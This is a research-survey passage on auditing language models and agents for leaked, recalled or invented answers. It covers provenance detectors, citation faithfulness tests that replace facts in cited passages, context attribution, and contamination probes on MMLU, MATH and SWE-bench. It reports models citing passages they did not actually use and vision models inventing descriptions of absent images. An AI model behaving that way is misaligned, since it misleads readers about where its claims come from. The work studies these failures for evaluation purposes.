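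The split also defeated a detector that had worked well before. For each source s that the agent saw, let r_q(s) be the share of the question's content words that appear in the source, and r_a(s) the share of the words in the agent's answer. The score of a run is

coloc = max over s of r_q(s) × r_a(s).

A high score means one source covers both the question and the answer, as a leaked copy of a test item would. The figures below are invented, but the products in the first and last rows are close to typical scores in the experiment.

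| Source | r_q | r_a | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paragraph with the whole answer added | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Split answer: source with the film and the key | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Split answer: source with the key and the name | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Ordinary paragraph in an honest run | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

When one source contains the whole answer, runs that acquired it score above honest runs, and the AUROC was between 0.925 and 0.968 for the three models. If the answer is split across two sources, each covers only half of what the detector needs, so the product is close to zero for both and the run can score below an honest one. This reduced the AUROC to 0.376 for Llama and 0.142 for Qwen.

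Part of this failure comes from the test's design, because Luo and Peng kept only questions where neither added source could score above 0.25. The samples are also small, with 25 acquired answers for Llama and 12 for Qwen, and Llama's interval (0.210 to 0.555) includes chance. Reversing the detector would give 0.858 for Qwen on split answers, but it would then fail on whole ones. An auditor doesn't know in advance which kind of leak to expect.

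### A lead that disappeared

Qwen2.5-32B led Qwen2.5-14B by 5.0 points under CLEAN. Under GOLD the difference was −0.6 points, with an interval from −5.2 to 4.1. The lead was no longer visible, but this doesn't show that the smaller model had become better. The smaller model had more failures that the supplied answer could correct. It failed 178 attempts under CLEAN, and 95 of these succeeded under GOLD when it was shown the added sentence. The same happened in 68 of the larger model's 151 failures.

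The evidence for this shrinkage is weak, because the interval for the change in the lead, −10.9 to −0.2, barely excludes zero. But some shrinkage is expected when every model gets the same help, because the better model has less room to improve. In Cursor's audit of coding agents, the leak had the opposite effect and more than doubled Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 4.6. The agents in that audit had to find the fix themselves, and the newer model apparently did so more often. A leak can therefore make the gap between models look smaller or larger, depending on whether they differ more in how much they need the answer or in how often they look for it.

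AcquaBench measures only the need for provenance checks, not how often agents meet leaks in practice. The agents find the added sentence in the paragraphs they are supposed to search, so they break no rule by believing it. The models are also small and date from 2024. Current frontier models probably know many more of the answers already, so supplying a right answer would raise their scores less, and nobody has tested whether they are better at resisting a wrong one. The benchmark's answers are also short. They average about 2.5 words for the questions that Luo and Peng kept, compared with 8.2 for those they rejected.

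### What the averages leave open about a single run

Luo and Peng label an individual answer as acquired if the agent failed under CLEAN, succeeded under GOLD and saw the added sentence before it replied. The style check shows that meeting these conditions doesn't prove the agent used the supplied answer. In that test, Llama failed 80 of the 135 questions under CLEAN. It succeeded on 35 of those 80 when given the right answer, all of which got the label, but it also succeeded on 11 when given the wrong answer. If a similar number of the 35 succeeded for reasons unrelated to the supplied answer, about a third of the labels are wrong, and we can't tell which from the individual records.

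Results also changed in the other direction in the main test, where at least 15 of Llama's 286 successes under CLEAN became failures under GOLD, although the agent had lost no information it needed. The models ran without random sampling, so random word choice can't explain this. Evidently, small changes to the text can change what a model does.

To learn more about one run, an evaluator could return to the point where the agent opened the leaked record, replace the answer with a false one, and let the agent continue several times. In the probation officer run, this would show whether the agent stuck to the years it had already found or switched to the ones in the dataset. Han, Wang, Pang and their colleagues compared groups of questions, compared moments within a run, or blocked sources, but didn't swap the leaked answer for a wrong one.

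## Changing a fact in the cited passage

Replacing an answer with a false one also works as a test when nothing has leaked. Many chatbots search for documents and cite them, and readers naturally assume that a claim came from the document cited. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested this assumption by changing a fact in the documents and asking the model the same question again.

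Chatbots of this kind use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search program finds passages related to the user's question and adds them to the prompt. The model then writes an answer with numbered markers that cite particular passages. It can draw on the passages or on what it learned in training, but the markers can cite only the passages.

### How evaluators check citations

The usual check compares the claim with the cited passage. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) standardized this check as Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A sentence s is attributable to a passage P if an ordinary reader would accept "According to P, s".

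Suppose a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system answers 25. The annotator first expands the answer into a sentence that makes sense alone, "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released." The passage gives his date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release date as November 1968. A reader can work out his age from these dates, so the sentence passes. Annotators don't judge whether the passage is true. AIS tests whether the claim can be derived from the passage, but not whether the model derived it from there.

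Human annotation is slow, so Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, automated the check in a benchmark called ALCE. They used an entailment model, which is a classifier trained to decide whether one text implies another. ALCE has two citation scores:

- **Citation recall** is the share of sentences that the cited passages, taken together, entail.
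- **Citation precision** is the share of citations that are relevant. A citation is irrelevant if its passage doesn't entail the sentence alone and the remaining passages still entail it together. If the sentence as a whole lacks support, all its citations count as failures.

Suppose a sentence cites passages 2, 4 and 5. If passages 4 and 5 together entail the sentence and passage 2 alone doesn't, the citation to passage 2 is irrelevant. ChatGPT, given five passages per question, had a citation recall of 73.6% on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions.

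Later checkers work on smaller units. *ALiiCE* (2024) splits a sentence into single claims, because ALCE can penalise a reasonable citation. ALCE treats a passage as irrelevant if it supports only the second fact in a sentence and another passage supports both. Several long passages joined together can also exceed an entailment model's input limit. The survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025) describes a further change, the use of language models instead of entailment models to judge support.

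*TROVE* (Zhu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) introduces a dataset that links each sentence of a text to particular source sentences and labels the relation as quotation, compression, inference or other. The best of 11 models had an average F1 score of only 51 out of 100 for finding the sources and naming the relation. Inference was hard to recognise, and even with a search step, GPT-4o labelled 311 of 672 inferences as compression. The texts come from existing datasets and include no model-generated writing. Annotators worked out the links afterwards by comparing sentences, so the labels describe how two texts are related and can't show what a model used.

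### Support without origin

One of ALCE's baselines shows how often a passage can support a claim that didn't come from it. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer the ASQA questions without any passages. A search program then found the best-matching passage for each sentence and added it as a citation. The entailment model judged 26.7% of the sentences to be fully supported, even though none came from the cited passages. ChatGPT's answers were almost as accurate without passages as with them (38.3% against 40.4%).

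The software added the citations in that baseline, so nobody would expect them to show where the answer came from. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) argues that a model can do the same thing when it writes its own citations. Given a passage stating that Berlin is the capital of Germany, a model can answer from memory, notice that the passage agrees, and cite it. The paper calls this *post-rationalisation*, and a support check can't detect it.

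They therefore call a citation *faithful* only if the passage supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. To look for unfaithful citations, they took short phrases from the answers of Command R+, a model trained to cite documents, and appended each phrase to another passage. A phrase such as "Emperor penguin" isn't evidence by itself, so the model shouldn't cite the altered passage for it. When the model repeated the phrase in its new answer, it cited the altered passage in 12% of cases if that passage had been chosen at random, 57% if the model had considered it relevant but never cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

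This is good evidence that the model chooses citations partly by matching words. It's weaker evidence about where the answers came from, because the passage that originally supported the phrase was normally still in the prompt. The model could have taken the answer from that passage and then cited the wrong one. The 57% also comes from a condition designed to provoke the error, so it isn't an estimate of how often the error happens in normal use.

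### Replacing a value and asking again

Abbas and colleagues test the answer itself. Their procedure has four steps.

1. The model answers a question from retrieved passages and cites them.
2. Software finds a number, usually a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages. It skips numbers that also appear in the question.
3. The software replaces the number with a false one everywhere in the passages, including the titles.
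4. The model answers the question again from the altered passages.

If the new answer contains the false number, the claim is *contextual*, meaning that it depended on the passages. If the answer still contains the original number, the claim is *parametric*, meaning that the model recalled it from its parameters, the values it learned in training. If the answer contains neither number or both, the case is normally undecided.

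One question was when the Seljuk Empire began and ended. The software changed 1037 to 1866 in all the passages, but Qwen2.5-7B still wrote that the empire began in 1037, so this claim is parametric. The model cited two passages for it, neither of which still contained that year. For a question about the first iPhone, the altered passages gave the year as 1967, and the same model wrote that Apple released it on June 29, 1967. This claim is contextual, although the date is obviously wrong.

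Abbas and colleagues asked each of six open models 800 ASQA questions. They labeled 417 to 498 claims per model after discarding 19% to 24% of eligible cases as undecided.

| Model | Parametric claims | Parametric rate | Parametric claims with a citation | Contextual claims with a citation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6 of 498 | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27 of 417 | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
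| Qwen2.5-3B | 38 of 456 | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35 of 426 | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56 of 420 | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70 of 446 | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

The rate rises with size within the Qwen family, probably because larger models memorize more. Most of the evidence for this comes from comparing the smallest and largest Qwen models, since the intervals for the three largest overlap. Model family matters at least as much as size. Llama-3.1-8B has almost twice the rate of Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size. All six models are small by current standards, and nobody has checked whether the trend continues in frontier models.

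The two citation columns are more worrying than the rates, because the four larger models cited passages for 89% to 100% of their parametric claims, about as often as for contextual ones. A citation is therefore almost no evidence that the model used the passage.

### How much the rate depends on the test

The choice of false number affects the rate. It shouldn't, because whether the model's first answer came from memory was settled before anyone chose the number.

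| Distance of the false year from the true one | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years (default) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model that ignored the passages would repeat its own year at every distance. On Qwen2.5-7B, this can be true of at most about 4.6% of the claims. In the rest of the parametric cases at longer distances, the model seems to have compared the passage with its memory and rejected a date that looked wrong. Rejecting such a date is reasonable, and doesn't show that the model ignored the true date when the passages contained it. Abbas and colleagues accept this point. They say they measure resistance to contradicting evidence, and regard the smallest change as the closest approximation to provenance.

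The Seljuk example is an extreme case of this problem. The software treats a number as a year only if it lies between 1600 and 2029, and multiplies any other number by some factor. It therefore moved the founding of a medieval empire by more than 800 years, and a model trained on any material about the subject could reasonably reject the new date.

The prompt affects the rate too. ALCE prompts include worked examples of answers with citations. On Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 5.4% with no examples and 12.6% with four. The number of retrieved passages made no clear difference.

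The first version of Abbas and colleagues' software changed the text of the passages but not the titles, which caused its largest error. In a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics", for example, it would change 2016 to 2029 only in the text. A model that read 2016 in the title had used the passage, but the software labelled the claim parametric. Abbas and colleagues found the error when people labelled 97 cases without seeing the automatic labels. These people disagreed with the software on 18 cases, 15 of them because of this error.

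Correcting the titles and dropping cases where the question revealed the number lowered the rate from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 12.4% to 6.5% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama. On QAMPARI, a set of questions with lists as answers, the rate fell from 16.2% to 2.4%. Abbas and colleagues had at first taken the uncorrected rates for a stable finding because all of them were between 12% and 23%.

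Some leaks could remain after the correction. If a passage gives George Harrison's date of birth and his age when the album came out, a model can still work out 1968 after the software has changed the release date. The software would then label the year as recalled from memory, even though the model derived it from the passage.

#### The model that noticed

Qwen2.5-14B often gave the false number from the passages, added the true one, and wrote that the source looked wrong, which the procedure hadn't allowed for. When asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, it answered December 20, 2029, and added that the dates seemed too high and might be an error. It gave this kind of answer in 140 cases, about a quarter of its total, while Qwen2.5-7B did so in one case and Llama in five. Impossible dates can't fully explain this, since Qwen2.5-14B still wrote that the source looked wrong in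 43 cases where the false year was within five years of the true one.

Abbas and colleagues count these answers as contextual because they include the false number. Leaving them out would raise the model's parametric rate from 13.3% to 20.0%, and counting them as parametric would raise it to 47%. The human labellers leaned towards counting them as parametric. In a second check, on 120 answers from this model, the majority vote matched 82.8% of the software's labels. In 18 of the 20 disagreements, people chose "parametric" where the software had chosen "contextual", and 15 of those answers followed the passage while objecting to it. An answer that reports both dates and explains the conflict drew on both sources, so neither label fits it well.

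### Why the entailment models failed

Abbas and colleagues also checked whether an entailment model could identify the parametric claims. Its AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.55 on the six models, no better than chance. Three other entailment models did no better overall. The mean AUROC across all 24 combinations of entailment model and tested model was 0.53. The highest was 0.65, on the smallest Qwen model, which has only six parametric claims.

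They attribute this to models that answer from memory citing passages that agree with their answers, so the support check passes. That explanation works for ordinary passages but not for this result, because here the passages no longer agreed with the answers from memory. For Qwen2.5-7B, the cited passage contained the claimed number in none of the 35 parametric cases and in 96.5% of the contextual ones. The entailment model should have detected the contradiction, but it gave the parametric claims a higher average score (0.33 against 0.21). Its scores apparently reflected the shared subject matter and not the changed year.

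A program that searched for the number in the cited passage would have separated the two groups almost perfectly, with an AUROC of about 0.98. A language model judge, which Abbas and colleagues didn't test, would probably also detect many of the changed dates. Neither method would be useful on the original passages, because the true number is in the passage whether the model took it from there or from memory. Even a perfect support checker would give both claims the same result.

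### Deleting passages

*Context attribution* is the task of identifying which parts of the prompt led to a statement. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) calls this contributive attribution, as distinct from corroborative attribution, which identifies sources that support the statement. Contributive attribution should identify a sentence that led to the statement even if the model misread it.

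The simplest method is *leave-one-out*. The evaluator removes one passage, keeps the original statement fixed, and measures how much less probable the model now finds it:

score of passage i = log p(statement | all passages) − log p(statement | all passages except i).

This requires a separate run for every passage or sentence. *AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the computation, in part by running a smaller model in place of the original, but the smaller the substitute, the less its scores reflect the original model.

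Leave-one-out also works poorly when passages repeat the same fact. Suppose two passages give the year 1037, and the model's probability of writing 1037 changes as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Passages kept | Probability p | Log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| Either one alone | 0.88 | 1.99 |
| Neither | 0.30 | −0.85 |

Removing one passage hardly matters because the other remains, so each gets a leave-one-out score of only 0.02. Together they make a large difference.

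ContextCite deals with this by deleting sources at random. In each run it keeps or drops every source with equal chance and records the log-odds of the original statement. It then fits a simple model of the results, called a surrogate:

log-odds ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d,

where v_i is 1 if source i was kept and 0 if it was dropped. The weight w_i is the score of source i. In the example, fitting all four combinations gives each passage a weight of about 1.5, so ContextCite recognises that both matter. The fitting method, LASSO, also penalises large weights and so sets most of them to zero. This suits the problem because a statement usually depends on just a few sources, and it means that fewer runs are needed. In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues scored 98 sentences with 32 runs, where leave-one-out would have needed 98.

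ContextCite works well for its intended purpose. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid malicious instructions in the prompt, it ranked those instructions as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. But on the labels from the replacement test, it did no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.507 when Abbas and colleagues ran it on Qwen2.5-7B with 64 deletions per claim. Leave-one-out scored 0.541 on the same claims and between 0.541 and 0.667 across the six models.

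Repetition can't be the main problem, because the method that handles it better did slightly worse. Abbas and colleagues suggest that deleting a passage tests something different from changing a fact in it. Deletion removes some support for the model's answer but doesn't give it a competing answer to choose. A false value makes the passage conflict with the model's memory, and the new answer shows which one the model followed.

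The influence scores in ProvenAI, by Faizan and Alharthi, also rely on deletion. The system removes one document at a time, generates a new answer, and scores the change in wording and citations from 0 to 1. It labels a cited document "hallucinated citation" if its score is below the cut-off, and an uncited one "uncited influential" if its score is above it. In the system's one worked example, the ten documents had a mean score of 0.97. Since no score can exceed 1, even the lowest must have been at least about 0.65. The "weak" influence of one cited document is therefore weak only compared with the other nine. Such high scores suggest that the model reworded its answer whenever the prompt changed, which is little evidence of where the answer came from.

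### Comparing probabilities with and without the passages

The method that best matched the labels removes all the passages at once and measures the effect at a single point in the answer. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assign a probability to every possible next token. An evaluator can compare the probability of the disputed number with and without the passages.

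Suppose the model gives 1037 a probability of 0.97 with the passages and 0.80 without them. The log-probability rises by only 0.19, because the model could already produce the date from memory. For an obscure date, the probability might go from 0.01 to 0.95, a rise of 4.55 in log-probability. A small change therefore suggests that the answer came from memory. Abbas and colleagues mainly use a related measure, the change in the entropy of the model's next-token distribution, which reflects how uncertain the model is about the next token.

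| Method | What it measures | AUROC across the six models | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token comparison | Effect of all the passages on the disputed number | 0.70 to 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Sentence comparison | Effect of all the passages on the whole sentence | 0.62 to 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Leave-one-out | Largest effect of removing one passage | 0.54 to 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Entailment model | Support from the best-matching passage | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.51 |

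Looking only at the one token that states the disputed fact helps because a sentence contains perhaps a dozen tokens, and averaging over the others weakens the signal.

The mean of 0.79 somewhat overstates the detector's performance. The highest value comes from the smallest Qwen model, which had only six parametric claims, and the three largest models average 0.74. The test also specified which number to examine. In practice, the detector would have to score every number in an answer and pick the most suspicious one. On Qwen2.5-7B, doing so lowered the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.67. The method also needs token probabilities in a form that the companies behind closed frontier models don't provide.

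Token probabilities measured only with the passages present were useless, with an AUROC close to 0.5 on most models, and this result seems robust. Once the answer is in the prompt, the model assigns it a high probability whether or not it could have given that answer without the passages.

### One right flag in five

Most claims are contextual, so even a fairly good detector produces mostly false alarms. Let π be the share of parametric claims, s the share of those that the detector flags, and f the share of contextual claims that it flags by mistake. The share of flags that are right, or precision, is

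πs / (πs + (1 − π)f).

At Qwen2.5-7B's rate of 8.2%, 82 of 1,000 claims are parametric and 918 are contextual. A hypothetical detector with s = 70% and f = 25%, which is roughly what an AUROC of 0.8 allows, would flag about 57 of the parametric claims and 230 of the contextual ones, so about one in five of its 287 flags would be right. That share would be about one in three at Llama's rate of 15.7%, and about one in eight at the 4.6% measured with the smallest change of year.

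If missing a parametric claim is c times as bad as raising a false alarm, such flags are worth having only when their precision exceeds 1/(1 + c). If the two errors are equally bad, more than half the flags must be right. The real detector fell short of that on all six models, with a best precision of 45% on Qwen2.5-14B. Weighting the errors equally may be too strict, because a false alarm only makes a reader check a sound citation. But even when Abbas and colleagues counted a missed claim as three times as bad, flagging brought no benefit on three of the models. On Qwen2.5-14B, it reduced the weighted error total by 32%.

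### What the model knew and what it used

A better detector of the same kind wouldn't solve the problem. Abbas and colleagues split Qwen2.5-7B's claims by whether the model could produce the number without any passages. Evaluators also use this test on its own to find recalled answers.

| Without the passages, the model | Claims | Parametric | Contextual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gave the number | 220 | 29 (13.2%) | 191 |
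| did not give it | 205 | 6 (2.9%) | 199 |

The model was more than four times as likely to give a parametric answer when it had memorized the original number. But in 191 of the 220 cases where it had, it still answered from the altered passages. A detector that identified exactly which numbers the model had memorized would flag all 220 claims as parametric and be right about only 29. Among these claims, the AUROC of the token comparison fell from 0.78 to 0.65.

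Abbas and colleagues conclude that the detector measures what information the model had, not what it used. The two are hard to separate because the passage and the model's memory usually agree in ordinary use. The model may well draw on both, in which case the claim has no single source. The replacement test shows only which source determines the answer when they conflict.

An auditor can skip the detector and run the replacement test directly on a single important claim. The test requires generating one more answer but doesn't need token probabilities, so it also works on closed models. The auditor should choose a plausible false value and search the whole prompt for other occurrences of the true one.

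## Hiding part of the task to detect recalled or invented answers

An auditor can also remove a fact instead of replacing it, such as Thursday's reading in the rainfall table. The correct response is then that a reading is missing. If the model still answers 14, it probably recalled the number, used a clue the auditor overlooked, or guessed correctly. An answer of 13 would mean it used an invented reading of 16 for Thursday, and an answer of 12 would mean it averaged only the other three days.

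The test needs no trace and works on closed models. But it shows what a model can do without the hidden part, which isn't necessarily what it does when given the full task.

### Correcting for guesses

Many of these tests are multiple-choice, so the auditor has to correct the score for lucky guesses. Suppose again that the model guesses evenly among m options whenever it can't identify the answer. If it can identify a share k of the answers despite the missing part, its score is

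p = k + (1 − k)/m, which gives k = (mp − 1)/(m − 1).

With four options, k = (4p − 1)/3, so a score of 25% gives a k of zero and a score of 40% gives a k of 20%. At 40%, half of the correct answers are therefore lucky guesses, and the auditor cannot tell from the score which ones they are.

The formula assumes that the model either identifies the answer or guesses at random among all the options. If it could rule out two options on every question and guessed between the others, it would score 50%. The formula would then give a k of 33%, even though the model had never identified an answer outright. Small tests also add noise: on 100 questions, a pure guesser can score anywhere from about 17% to 33%.

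### Showing the options without the question

In *Does Question Really Matter?*, Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran 17 open models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, once normally and once with the question deleted. They left out chat models, which may have learned to refuse a prompt that contains no question.

Their two most notable results are on MMLU, a collection of exam questions from 57 subjects, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most coherent continuation of a short passage. The last two columns include the correction for guessing.

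| Model and benchmark | Score with question | Score with options only | k with question | k with options only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-72B, MMLU | 82.7% | 48.8% | 77% | 32% |
| InternLM-2.5-7B, HellaSwag | 89.2% | 74.9% | 86% | 67% |

Cao and colleagues also point out that almost every model kept more than half of its MMLU score without the questions. Guessing can explain part of this, since a model that normally scores 50% would keep half its score by guessing.

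To find the cause, they first shuffled the options, which made almost no difference (the average on one science benchmark went from 38.37% to 38.19%), so the models weren't just favouring a position that often held the right answer. They then replaced the three wrong options with wrong options from other questions in the same subject, and Qwen2-72B's score on MMLU fell from 48.8% to 35.3%. They conclude that the models had mostly memorized particular sets of options along with their answers.

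However, the swap removes clues as well as familiar sets of options. For example, if the options are 12 m/s, 12 km/h, 15 m/s and 12 m, the first shares its number or its unit with each of the others, which suggests that the test writer started from it and varied it. Replacing the other three removes that clue, whether or not the model had seen the question before.

A training experiment by Cao and colleagues gives better evidence. They trained LLaMA-2-7B on questions from 15 MMLU subjects and kept 15 other subjects as a control. The model's score when shown only the answer options rose from 30.8% to 63.1% on the subjects it was trained on and from 27.7% to 36.5% on the control subjects. Exposure to the test can therefore produce a high score without the questions. But the model wasn't trained on the control questions, so remembering them can't explain its gain of almost 9 points there. It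 presumably got better at recognizing what right answers look like. The experiment doesn't show that exposure produced the published models' scores.

Cao and colleagues turned the idea into a detector that shows the options in four random orders and flags a question if the model picks the right answer at least twice. Random guessing would get 26% of questions flagged, and the precision and recall they reported imply that the detector flagged the same share of clean questions in their test. Requiring the right answer all four times should cut false alarms from guessing to 0.4%, but the detector still flagged about 5% of the clean questions and caught only 58% of the leaked ones. Some of those false alarms may occur because a model picks one option for its wording, whatever the order, and that option happens to be correct.

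The leaked questions in this test all came from HellaSwag and the clean ones all came from MMLU, so part of the detector's success could come from differences between the two benchmarks.

### Cutting a question in half

Hidayat, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation*, used a cleaner design. They picked 600 questions that a model had answered wrongly on one benchmark, trained the model on 300 of them, and checked which detectors could distinguish those 300 from the rest. They did this for four models on both MMLU and HellaSwag.

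One detector gives the model only the last seven words of a question and flags the question if the model still answers correctly. Its F1 score ranged from 50.5 to 71.0 out of 100 across eight settings. Flagging all 600 questions would score 66.7, and the detector beat that in only four settings.

The seven words left in a shortened question can be enough to guess the answer. One shortened question reads "gravitational force. This is an example of", followed by four terms for ways plants grow. Anyone who knows the terms could guess that the answer is negative gravitropism. The detector can also miss leaked questions, because a model can memorize a question's text and still choose the wrong option. Among MMLU questions that a better detector flagged as leaked, DeepSeek-7B answered 39% correctly, compared with 96% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

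The better detector hides the options and prompts the model to write them out. It scored between 81.9 and 100, probably because a model is unlikely to reproduce a long option word for word by chance. It raises false alarms on common options such as "True" and "False".

Applied to the full benchmarks, the word-for-word test flagged between 3.6% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) and 39.1% (Qwen2.5-7B) of MMLU, but no more than 0.25% of HellaSwag for any model. This is hard to reconcile with Cao and colleagues' account, because they found the most severe bias in HellaSwag. The mismatch may arise because the two groups mostly tested different models, and because a word-for-word test misses looser kinds of memory. But HellaSwag's right endings may also read more naturally than the wrong ones, in which case clues explain more of the 74.9% than Cao and colleagues allow.

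#### Half a mathematics problem

Lucky guesses matter much less when the model has to write the answer itself. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the beginning of a mathematics problem and let them continue. The table shows how often each model reproduced the rest of the problem exactly. MATH-500 is an older public benchmark, and the LiveMathBench version used here dates from May 2025.

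| Benchmark | Part of the problem shown | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | 80% | 65.8% | 17.8% |
| MATH-500 | 60% | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| MATH-500 | 40% | 39.2% | 0.6% |
| LiveMathBench | 80% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| LiveMathBench | 60% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Given only 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen gave the right answer 53.6% of the time and Llama 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, the rates were 2.0% for Qwen and 1.0% for Llama.

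The AIME, a yearly mathematics contest, is a good control because its format stays the same from year to year. Given 60% of each problem's text, Qwen restored 6 of the 30 problems from 2024 and none from 2025. These results are hard to explain unless Qwen had memorized some of the 2024 problems. Wu and colleagues report similar signs of memorization in the later Qwen3 models.

It is less clear whether Qwen memorized the answers as well as the questions. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B was given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", completed the question with "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power?", and went on to the correct answer, 7. It certainly recalled the question, but it may well have derived the answer by counting the divisors of 24 that are greater than 1.

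In a separate experiment, Wu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning with random rewards raised Qwen's MATH-500 score. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so this gain would be strange if the score measured reasoning. On freshly generated arithmetic, only correct rewards produced steady gains. They argue that the random rewards made the model more likely to produce answers it had already memorized. Some of the gain came from the model learning to handle the prompt format.

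### Naming the faulty file without seeing the code

A trace shows the command a coding agent ran to look up a published fix, but not whether the agent remembered one, so evaluators have to test for recall separately.

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave models a project's name and the text of a bug report, but no code or list of files, and asked which file needed changing. The best accuracy was 76% on SWE-bench Verified, whose projects each have hundreds of files, and 53% on 245 similar tasks from seven popular projects outside the benchmark.

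The 76% doesn't measure recall of the fix, because bug reports often reveal which file to change. *Agentless* (2024) found that around half of the reports in SWE-bench Lite, a related set, name the file. Liang and colleagues therefore also calculated accuracy on reports that contain no file path or import statement, though a class name can be nearly as revealing. A model may also know how a project arranges its files, which is general knowledge that a good programmer brings to the task.

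The 23-point gap is better evidence, because clues and general knowledge should help on both sets. But it isn't a clean measure, because memory may also contribute to the 53%. The outside projects include NumPy and PyTorch, whose code has been public for years.

In a second test, Liang and colleagues deleted the functions that the original fix had changed and asked models to rewrite them without seeing their specifications. They then measured the share of five-token sequences that matched the real code. The overlap reached 35% on SWE-bench and 18% on other benchmarks. Common coding habits can produce some overlap on any benchmark, but they don't explain why it was nearly twice as high on SWE-bench.

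#### Disguising the project

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-Flash. They revealed each bug report piece by piece, starting with the task's identifier, while human experts looked for details in the model's replies that hadn't yet appeared in the prompt. Every model showed some recall on more than 65% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks. That figure includes naming the right file or function, which a model can sometimes infer. On more than 18% of the tasks, models produced parts of the actual fix or details of its tests, which are much harder to infer.

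Testing what a model recalls before a run doesn't measure how much that recall helps during the run, so Chen and colleagues also disguised the projects. They reworded the bug report, renamed files and functions, reordered the code, and rewrote the code near the bug without changing what it does. Django's QuerySet might become LedgerSuite. The bug stayed the same, and software restored the original names in the agent's commands and final patch.

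| Model and tasks | Solved, original | Solved, disguised | Increase in actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 116% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (300 tasks with the clearest recall) | 56.7% | 42.3% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, tasks newer than the model | 17.3% | 17.3% | 8% |

Renaming caused most of the drop in scores. On its own, it lowered the first three models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the bug report lowered scores by at most 2.0.

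One objection is that bad names would slow down anybody, since "Query" describes what the code does and "Ledger" doesn't. The number of actions is the more persuasive evidence against this. It rose by 76% on the old tasks and by only 8% on the new ones, although the names had become equally unhelpful in both. The last row of the table is weaker evidence. GPT-5.4-mini solved as many of the new tasks in disguise as without it, but that was only 19 of the 110. If the disguise had reduced its solves by the same proportion as on the older tasks, it would have solved four or five fewer, and chance variation could easily hide a drop that small.

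If an agent slows down when a project is disguised, that doesn't prove it recalled the fix in the original, as one Django bug shows. In the original project, the agent searched for a familiar name, found the faulty code almost at once, and finished in 37 actions. In the disguised project it needed 217 actions, but Chen and colleagues report that it submitted the same patch. Familiarity had saved it a long search, but it could evidently find the fix without the familiar names. Similarly, a model that can recite an answer may not be relying on that memory. In the tests with altered passages, Qwen2.5-7B usually followed the passage even when it had memorized the original number.

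### Questions that can no longer be answered

If the answer can't be worked out without the hidden part, an auditor can also check whether the model invents one. When Llama continued the problem about 2²⁴, it made up a different ending about divisors, added five answer options, and chose 16. This was reasonable, since its basic training is to continue text and nobody had asked it to report missing information. A fair test has to tell the model that it may decline to answer.

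The test also has to include the complete version of each question, because a model that declines everything would pass a test made up only of unanswerable questions. For example, a model that declines 90% of the incomplete questions and 30% of the complete ones would rarely invent answers, but it would also decline many questions it could have answered.

#### Images that were never there

Recent work applies this test to vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The auditor asks about an image but supplies none, or supplies a blank one. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that models often describe the absent image anyway, including details that would justify their answer. These descriptions were not noticeably different from the models' descriptions of real images, so a reader can't tell from the level of visual detail whether a model used an image.

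Some of these answers are correct. According to *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), Asadi and colleagues found that on three benchmarks at least one frontier model could answer three quarters of the questions without the image. The wording of a question often makes its answer predictable, and a model may also remember the test. In the *MIRAGE* experiments, just mentioning the benchmark's name raised accuracy significantly. This suggests that models remember the test, though the name could also help a model guess what kind of answer the benchmark favours.

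A correct answer and the description supporting it can come from different sources. For example, a model might recall that the answer is "left lung" and then invent a shadow on the left side of a scan it never received.

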